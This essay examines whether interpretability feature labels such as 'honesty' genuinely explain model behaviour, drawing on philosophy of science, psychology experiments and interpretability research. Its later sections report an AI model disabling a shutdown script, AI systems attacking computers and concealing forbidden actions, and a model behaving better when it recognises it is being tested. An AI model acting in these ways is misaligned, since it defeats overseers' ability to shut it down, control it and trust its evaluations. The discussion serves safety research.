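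Ferrao and colleagues prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions, every change the adapter makes is equivalent to a restricted form of LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. LoRA could therefore reproduce what the adapter does to a given input, but unrestricted LoRA or full training might still rely on different features.

Independent evidence supports the idea that preference training rewards formatting. Bhalla and colleagues counted bold text, tables and emojis directly in a model's answers and found more of them after training on Dolci. The only evidence so far that honesty features contribute little comes from the adapter, and it is much stronger for the 2B model than for the 9B model.

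## The case that labels give a convincing story instead of an explanation

A developer adds an honesty feature's score to the reward, and the finished model makes fewer false statements. Asked why, the developer says, "The model is honest because we rewarded its honesty feature." Sceptics think this claim is easier to believe than it should be. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to build interpretability into models from the start, but even they warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account fails under scrutiny. They worry that it could give auditors false confidence in a model's safety.

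The criticism comes from philosophers of science, who have tried to work out what an explanation must contain, and from psychologists, who have found that people often feel they understand something when they don't.

### Deriving honesty from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one general law. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) illustrates the difference between a law and a coincidence. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, and it can explain why a particular balloon grew. If everyone who sat on one town's school board in 1964 happened to be bald, that would be a coincidence, and it couldn't explain why any particular member had no hair.

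The mathematics of preference training gives the developer something close to a law. If $s$ is the feature's score and the reward is $r + \lambda s$, the best policy gives two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{(r_1 - r_2) + \lambda(s_1 - s_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If $r$ is the same for both answers, the balance therefore shifts towards the one with the higher score on the feature. This follows deductively for the best policy, which real training only approaches. But it shows only that the model will favour answers with high scores. To conclude that the model will favour honest answers, the developer must also assume that high-scoring answers are honest, and the only support for that assumption is the label. A researcher who wrote the label after reading 20 passages may have found a connection that holds generally,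 or something that happened to be true of those passages. The assumption also has to hold for the new answers that training makes common.

A well-known flaw in Hempel's account is that a deduction can meet its conditions without being an explanation. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's position. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. An honesty feature could likewise predict honest answers without helping to produce them, if something else in the model determines the answer and the feature becomes active as a by-product.

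### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) avoids the flagpole problem by defining causes through interventions. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if someone could change $Y$ by changing $X$, without affecting $Y$ by any other route. Making a flagpole longer lengthens its shadow, but lowering the lamp lengthens the shadow without changing the pole. On this view, an explanation should let people work out what would have happened under different conditions, and the more conditions it covers, the better it is.

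The developer's sentence mixes up two possible causes, the reward during training and the feature in the finished model. Let $H$ be the share of honest answers. The effects of the two causes are

$$E_{\text{training}} = H(\text{trained with the score}) - H(\text{trained without it}),$$

$$E_{\text{now}} = H(\text{finished model, feature on}) - H(\text{finished model, feature off}).$$

To measure how much including the honesty score in the reward changes the model's honesty, the developer has to train a second model without it. Steering the finished model is enough to measure how much its honesty depends on the honesty feature. If 90 per cent of answers are honest with the score in the reward and 70 per cent without it, the reward's effect is 20 percentage points. If turning the feature off in the finished model still leaves 90 per cent of answers honest, the feature's effect is zero. In that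 case, the reward made the model more honest, but the feature isn't what makes it honest now. Training may have improved the model's recall of facts, for instance, and the feature may just respond to the result.

Even the 20 points don't show that the model learned from the part of the score that reflects honesty. Adding the score to the reward encourages everything that tends to accompany a high score, including cautious wording. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several things at once "fat-handed". Templeton and colleagues came closer to Woodward's standard when they strengthened a single honesty feature in a finished model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answer changed. However, they tried only one prompt of this kind.

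The developer's sentence also covers only one of Woodward's what-if questions, which is what would have happened without the reward. People who rely on the model will want to know whether it stays honest when a user hopes for a different answer, or when a lie would help it finish a task.

### How it possibly works and how it actually works

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver pointed out in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that biologists seldom explain things by citing laws and instead describe mechanisms, which are entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, calcium flows in, small packets release a chemical into the gap between them, and the chemical binds to receptors on the second cell. A textbook that left out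 the calcium would not explain how the pulse releases the chemical.

The developer's sentence mentions one entity, the honesty feature, and none of its activities. A fuller account might describe how the model responds when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia: early layers identify the country, middle layers retrieve "Canberra", a later component detects the conflict with the user's claim, the honesty feature activates, and the final layers raise the score of the word "no".

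That account is detailed, but it could be wrong at every step. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver distinguishes a how-possibly model, which describes how a set of parts might produce a behaviour, from a how-actually model, which describes the parts and activities that actually produce it. Many accounts fall between the two because the evidence for them is incomplete.

The model may instead have learned to contradict anything a user states confidently. It would then also reject the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. If the developer tests only false claims, either mechanism would pass, and the difference would appear only when a user confidently names Canberra. Including true claims would improve the test, but more complicated shortcuts could still pass, and the label "honesty" would seem to fit each of them until it failed.

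In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar distinction for neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activity, layer by layer. For example, a person can sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time or by calculating $100 \times 101 / 2$. Both methods give 5,050, but the first produces intermediate results of 1, 3, 6 and so on, while the second produces 10,100.

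They also set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms inside models. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities in it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. A sentence about what developers rewarded is mainly about training and gives no chain of causes inside the network.

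Researchers who look for the causal chain can still end up with an account of how a model might work rather than how it actually works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied how the same model performed an algorithmic task. Both teams' explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other. Explaining honesty in a commercial language model is much harder than explaining an algorithmic task.

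Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. This may be false for honesty. A model's true answers could come from thousands of small rules of thumb with little in common, and then no short label would be a how-actually explanation, however carefully chosen.

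### Where the honesty came from and what produces it now

Biologists can explain a hare's white winter coat by its origin or by its mechanism. The explanation by origin is that pale hares were harder for predators to see against snow, so more pale hares survived and had young. The explanation by mechanism describes how shorter days change the hare's hormones and how the new hairs grow without pigment. Someone could know the whole history of selection without knowing the mechanism, because any other way of growing pale fur would have hidden the hares equally well.

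A training signal leaves the mechanism open for a similar reason. Suppose the honesty score comes from a frozen copy of the original model, as in Goodfire's method for reducing hallucinations, so it depends only on the prompt and the answer. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r'(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)\Big],$$

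where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $r'$ includes the honesty score. The weights $\theta$ affect $J$ only through $\pi_\theta$, the probabilities of the answers. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on every training prompt have exactly the same $J$, even if one model compares claims with facts and the other uses a shortcut. Which of them training reaches depends on the starting weights and the path of gradient descent, and a description of the reward includes neither. On a prompt outside $\mathcal{D}$, the two models can give different answers.

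The argument weakens a little if the developer computes the score from the activity of the model being trained, not a frozen copy. The reward then depends directly on the model's internals and favours strong activity along the honesty direction. But later layers may still ignore that activity.

A concept layer like Steerling-8B's goes further, because each concept's contribution to a word's score is part of the calculation. If an honesty variable added 1.3 to the score of "no", that would be part of how the model produced the word. But it would explain only the last step, because the main body of the network, which sets the variable's value, would be as hard to interpret as before.

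Interpretability researchers more often have the opposite problem. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they have generally focused on describing the mechanisms in trained networks and worked less on how and why those mechanisms form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. McGrath's intentional design would help with this because it tracks which lessons the training data contain, but it would be a mistake to treat that training history as a description of the finished mechanism.

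### Lovely explanations and likely ones

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, people who see a feature labelled "honesty" learn what it is supposed to be for, and may easily mistake this for knowing how it works.

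Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) distinguishes likely explanations from lovely ones. The likeliest explanation is the one best supported by the evidence, while the loveliest is the one that would provide the most understanding if true. In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", which is very likely but not at all lovely. A good conspiracy theory is lovely because it connects many facts, but it is usually unlikely.

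Suppose a developer says that a model answered honestly because its "honesty" feature was active. If researchers gave the feature that name because it is active in honest answers, the explanation is nearly circular. If they mean that a single commitment to truth underlies all the model's answers, the explanation would tell us more if true, but it needs much more evidence.

A small calculation shows how little a good test result may add. Suppose a developer thinks it equally probable that the feature represents honesty and that it represents cautious wording. After training, the model makes fewer false statements. The developer would have expected this with a probability of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.8 on the second, since a cautious model also makes fewer claims that could be false. The probability that the feature represents honesty is now

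$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53.$$

The result fits the honesty explanation very well and raises its probability by only three percentage points.

Lipton believed that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that they are often right to. But he took seriously what he called Voltaire's objection, that we have no obvious reason to think we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds.

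The philosopher J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that a sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it strongly affects which explanations people accept. He attributes this sense partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight. Hindsight could easily affect a developer who rewards an honesty feature. The reward will seem like the obvious cause if the model becomes more honest, but if the model becomes evasive instead, it will seem just as obvious that the reward taught it to hedge.

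Even highly competent people can mistake a convincing story for an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) recounts how Isaac Newton correctly calculated in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, then gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. The paper lists several such illusions, including the belief that we understand how memories form because we know the anatomy of the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form them. Researchers who find a feature that is active during honest answers could easily make the same error and believe they understand how the model produces those answers.

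### Experiments on explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

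People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it wasn't simply general overconfidence.

Later experiments support the basic finding but make it harder to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In two preregistered experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, a control group copied a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The table gives average ratings on a 7-point scale.

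| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment: other items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Second experiment: control group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Third experiment: item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Third experiment: other items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Third experiment: control group | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell even in the control group. If we subtract that fall, explaining an item lowered its rating by only 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. Ratings of the other items fell at least as much, including, in the third experiment, unrelated subjects such as snow and trade with China. Trying to explain a zipper therefore seems to lower people's confidence in general more than it reveals a gap in what they know about zippers.

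Asking developers to write out every step from the feature labelled "honesty" to the honest answer might lower their confidence, but that wouldn't reveal which step was wrong. Scientists probably need such exercises too. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that they also sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.

### Experiments on irrelevant neuroscience

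In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues studied bad explanations that look a lot like feature labels. For each of 18 psychological phenomena, they wrote a good explanation that gave a reason and a bad one that restated the result. Half the time, they added neuroscience that contributed nothing to the explanation. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The added neuroscience attributed it to frontal lobe circuits "known to be involved in self-knowledge".

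In the study, 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts rated the explanations from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, and it raised the students' ratings of bad explanations too. It didn't raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

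Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with a different design in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. Their preregistered online experiment collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, well short of the planned 1,000 participants. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. In the original study, it had helped bad explanations more than good ones, but they found no evidence of this. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small difference, and even some experienced neuroscientists gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only repeated the result.

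Their classroom data are less favourable to the original finding, though they cover only one of the 18 phenomena, the curse of knowledge. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of it on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07.

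Väth and colleagues also cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. The evidence is much weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect.

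Research on labels applies even more closely to the developer's sentence. As *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that also name the phenomenon, even if the name is vacuous. "Its honesty feature was active" can appeal to people in much the same way, because it refers to the model's insides and names the behaviour that needs explaining.

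None of these experiments used explanations of AI models, so we can only guess how strongly feature labels mislead people. The effect is probably smaller for interpretability researchers than for the officials and customers who read their reports. People may also accept a label too easily even when it is correct.

### Simplifications that still give understanding

So far the argument has held the developer's sentence to a strict standard. Much of science would fail it too, because scientists constantly explain things with statements that they know to be false. The ideal gas law,

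$$PV = nRT,$$

treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, yet the law helps people understand why a sealed container builds up pressure when it gets hotter.

Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such statements felicitous falsehoods. She thinks they give understanding because they bring out something the real system shares with the simplified one, which the full truth could hide. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argues that idealisations are everywhere in science and that scientists often have no plan to remove them. She thinks this is reasonable because scientists want to understand particular causal patterns in a world too complex to describe completely. The best simplification depends on the pattern they care about.

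On this view, the honesty feature doesn't have to match honesty exactly. If rewarding it makes models more truthful on a wide range of questions, the developer has found a causal pattern. "Honesty" may be a good label for that pattern, even though the feature is also active on some cautious phrases and inactive during some honest answers. Listing every step of the calculation could make the explanation worse, because no one could make use of billions of multiplications.

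The comparison with gases also shows what a good simplification needs. Physicists have a more accurate equation, due to Johannes van der Waals, which allows for the size $b$ of the molecules and their attraction $a$:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

For one mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature in a 24.5-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation predict pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law's prediction is about 25 per cent higher. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law is safe to use and why it goes wrong, but a developer who labels a component "honesty" usually can't say for which prompts the label is accurate enough.

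In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding something in the world through an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity itself. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can contribute to understanding because doctors already have good evidence linking the look of a mole to the disease. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces contributes much less, however accurate it is, because scientists have little independent evidence about what would connect facial appearance to sexual orientation.

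Sullivan was writing about models as tools for studying the world. In the developer's case, the AI model is the thing to be explained, and the labelled account serves as the scientific model. Her argument still answers one objection to labelled features, that nobody could understand a network with billions of weights. People can understand a complex system through a simple account if they have good evidence that the account matches it. For a feature label, that evidence would have to come from tests of what the feature responds to and what it does, and labels often do poorly on these tests.

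In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, Daniel Heck (2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, so incompleteness alone can't make them illusions. He recommends that scientists treat explanations as provisional and use preregistration and formal models to find out where they fail. A developer isn't telling a just-so story if they present the label "honesty" as a working hypothesis and list results that would refute it.

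Trout's argument allows for this too. The philosopher Henk de Regt read him as dismissing understanding altogether, but Trout's reply, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that both philosophers identify understanding with abilities such as answering questions and making predictions. By that standard, developers understand a model if a label helps them predict answers they haven't seen, and how satisfied they feel with the label hardly matters.

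### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a list of explanatory virtues, properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Several have definitions precise enough to apply to the developer's sentence.

Accuracy is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data it was built on, $P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E)$. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that nobody had when it was written. A label written from a feature's top 20 passages should score well on accuracy almost automatically, so fruitfulness is the harder test.

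Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than one by one:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$$

Suppose that, under some explanation, a model has a 0.5 probability of answering honestly about history and a 0.5 probability of answering honestly about medicine. If the two were unrelated, the probability that both answers are honest would be 0.25. If one honesty mechanism produces both, that probability might be 0.45, which is 1.8 times as high. A developer who claims that one feature lies behind a model's honesty should expect a high ratio, with honesty appearing and disappearing across subjects together.

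Another virtue, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. Let $k(E)$ be the complexity of an explanation. It is hard to vary if small edits to it can't improve

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(\mathbf{x}_T \mid E) - k(E).$$

Weighing an explanation's complexity against how well it predicts the data catches explanations that fit only because of added exceptions. Suppose a model described as honest flatters upset users, and the developer adds "except when the user is upset" to the description. If those words add 25 bits of complexity, they are justified only if they make the data more than $2^{25}$ times as probable. When the old explanation gave each relevant answer a probability of one half and the new one predicts it with certainty, each answer contributes one bit of evidence, so the developer needs at least 26 such answers to justify the exception.

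Replacing "honesty" with "caution" is an even simpler edit. The two words are about equally complex, so if they also predict the data equally well, the score stays the same and the developer has no grounds for choosing the more reassuring one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAEs a mixed assessment. SAE explanations make testable predictions, and one set of features has to account for all the activity at a layer. But some active features have little effect on the model's output, which makes them free parameters that can fit the activity without explaining behaviour. Researchers also tend to add features without a clear justification. One remedy is to judge an SAE by the length of its whole description instead of the number of active features, which discourages splitting one concept into many features.

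The method they rate most highly is the compact proof, which uses an explanation of a model to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models, so compact proofs can't currently show whether a commercial model is honest.

The framework doesn't fully answer Voltaire's objection, because it still treats simplicity as a sign of truth, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of simplicity. They define conciseness as the length of $E$ given a background theory $B$. By this definition, "honesty" is a concise explanation only because readers already know a lot about honest people, for example that they usually intend to tell the truth and behave the same way when nobody is checking. If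 that background doesn't apply to a language model, the developer would have to spell out what does, and the explanation would no longer be short.

### What remains of the charge

Labels can sometimes provide explanations, so the claim that they only provide stories is too strong. Rewarding a labelled feature can help make a model honest, and comparing that model with one trained without the reward can provide evidence for this. Like the ideal gas law, an imperfect label can also give people real understanding if they know where it stops working.

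The narrower objection holds. Even a perfectly recorded training signal doesn't establish which mechanism the model learned, though the developer's "because" makes it sound as if it does. Someone might still trust the model because of its long history of honest answers, but that trust wouldn't depend on the explanation. Finding the word "honesty" satisfying isn't evidence either, since a mistaken label could be just as satisfying.

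In the earlier example, the developer could defend a more modest claim: "Adding this feature's score to the reward raised the share of honest answers on our test from 70 to 90 per cent, and we don't yet know how the model produces them." This is less appealing, but an auditor would know what to ask for next.

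## The case for trusting tested behaviour over explanations

Suppose a developer knows that rewarding an honesty feature made a model more honest, but not how the model now produces its answers. The developer could look for the mechanism, or could test the model on more questions and under harder conditions, and rely on it only as far as the results allow. Several philosophers defend the second approach, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved some way towards it. On this view, a wrong label on the honesty feature does little harm as long as the model keeps answering honestly.

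### Results that nobody can check step by step

Scientists already rely on computer simulations, such as climate simulations, that involve far more calculations than a person could check in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. If human limits make it impossible to know them all, he calls the process essentially opaque.

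Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treat these steps as an argument for the result. They point out that a person may not know the steps, either because the computer discards them before anyone sees them or because it keeps too many for anyone to have time to check. Labelled features help mostly with the first problem. The adapter that Ferrao and colleagues trained for the larger Gemma model makes 58 adjustments per token, or about 58,000 in a 1,000-token answer. An auditor could look up any one of them but couldn't realistically check them all.

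Durán and Formanek argue that we can be justified in believing the result of a large computation even though nobody can check its steps. If belief required checking the steps, nobody should believe the results of large computations. Their argument builds on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight can know that there is a cup on the table without knowing how the retina works.

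Their version, computational reliabilism, draws on four kinds of evidence. Verification and validation test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether its results fit the real system. Robustness analysis tests whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions. The other two are expert knowledge and the history of successes and failures with such simulations. Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms. He contrasts it with transparency, in which the justification comes from inside the algorithm.

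For the honesty reward, the corresponding evidence would be the model's answers to questions with known answers, its answers to reworded versions of those questions, the record of earlier models trained with the same method, and the judgement of specialists. This evidence is weaker than it is for a climate simulation, because programmers build a climate simulation from physical equations that have a long record of their own. Nobody writes equations for honesty into a language model, so almost all the support has to come from testing the finished model.

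A short calculation gives an idea of how much testing that takes. Suppose every answer has the same independent probability $p$ of being dishonest. The probability that $n$ test answers are all honest is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 test answers are all honest, the developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a dishonesty rate above about one in a thousand. A model that gives a million answers a day could still give a thousand dishonest ones. Humphreys raises a related worry that a single grave error, such as a facial recognition program identifying an innocent person as a criminal suspect, may be enough for us to stop calling a program reliable even if it is nearly always right. Developers can test more heavily for the gravest errors, but they need more tests as the errors get rarer.

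### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case about medical AI in 2019. He starts from the expectation that experts should be able to explain their decisions. Structural engineers usually can, because they know nearly all the causes that affect whether a bridge stands, but doctors often can't. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs because patients improved.

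London argues that medical theories are often less reliable than medical trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

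London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where people know little about the causes, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because doctors can read it, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis, and the hospital needs to show a benefit that makes up for this.

A well-known example seems to count against London's view. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, and found that a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have denied it to patients in great danger. London answers that hospitals should use a system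 only for tasks it has been tested on, and nobody had tested this one for allocating care. That seems right, but someone must first notice that predicting deaths and allocating care are different tasks. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider medical debate, finds compelling reasons to avoid unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not to avoid all unexplained medical AI. A doctor can overrule a diagnostic tool. Language models that carry out long tasks on their own are closer to the autonomous systems, so London's argument gives weaker support for relying on them.

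### Wanting interpretability for the sake of something else

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether opacity is the real problem. Krishnan first argues that words such as "interpretable" and "understandable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can determine whether a technical property amounts to interpretability. For example, an SAE's features are sparse, but there is no agreed definition by which sparse features count as understood.

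Krishnan also observes that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief in a result or the avoidance of discrimination. They can often get these things in other ways. For example, an auditor can check whether a lending algorithm discriminates by comparing its errors for different groups and examining the data it learned from. She concludes that people who speak of a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, which discourages the search for other solutions.

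Krishnan's argument implies that developers should ask what they wanted from the honesty feature instead of whether it is interpretable. Presumably they want the model to be honest when it matters, including when nobody is checking. The argument works only if some other method can achieve this, and it is much less clear that one exists here than in the lending example.

### Google DeepMind's turn to measured results

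Interpretability researchers have reached similar conclusions from experience. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, announced that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and judge its methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for problems researchers expect with future ones. One example is finding a hidden goal that researchers have planted in a model.

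One of the team's reasons was that progress on full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Most existing techniques also struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. SAEs still had significant error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off part of a model, the rest tends to compensate, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Models designed to be readable from the start had improved, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Current models had also begun to show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising when they are being tested, which gave researchers something more useful to measure.

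The SAE results are directly relevant to labelled components. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity with few active features. Google DeepMind now considers relying on this measure a serious tactical error, because nobody knew how useful a given improvement in it was. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, but they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows facts about.

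The team expected detectors that use labelled features to keep working on new kinds of text better than ordinary probes, but mostly found that they did not. This matters because many people trust labelled features for the same reason. A detector that uses a feature meaning "honesty" seems likely to work on new text, whereas an ordinary probe might have picked up some accident of its training examples. There are exceptions, including a study the team cites in which SAEs did better at detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

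Its working rule is now to try the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, the researchers guessed from its written reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model always complied once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, so the researchers had explained the behaviour and tested the explanation without examining any of the model's internal features.

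Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability tools by the same scores as simpler methods, they will keep the tools that score well, whether or not those tools help anyone understand a model. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that nobody could have forecast the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do.

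Researchers disagree about whether AI models can be fully understood. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Cammarata is far more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He offers this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, knowing each neuron's job only begins to explain how thousands of neurons together produce an honest answer.

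### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) described a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

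One reason is that Anthropic now has incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what internal reasoning led a model to act. Another is that reading a model's output may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

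The two teams have therefore both given up full decomposition as the main goal, but their reasons support different conclusions. In 2025 Google DeepMind was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become harder and so wants better tools for monitoring internal activity. Anthropic's shift supports judging those tools by their usefulness, but not the stronger view that outputs alone are enough.

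### When a model can recognise the test

Unlike an aspirin tablet, a language model may behave differently in a test than it does in ordinary use. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "evaluation awareness" from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

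This is the main objection to relying on a record of good behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $m$ when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share $d$ of all tests, its probability of passing $n$ of them is

$$\big(1-(1-d)\,m\big)^n.$$

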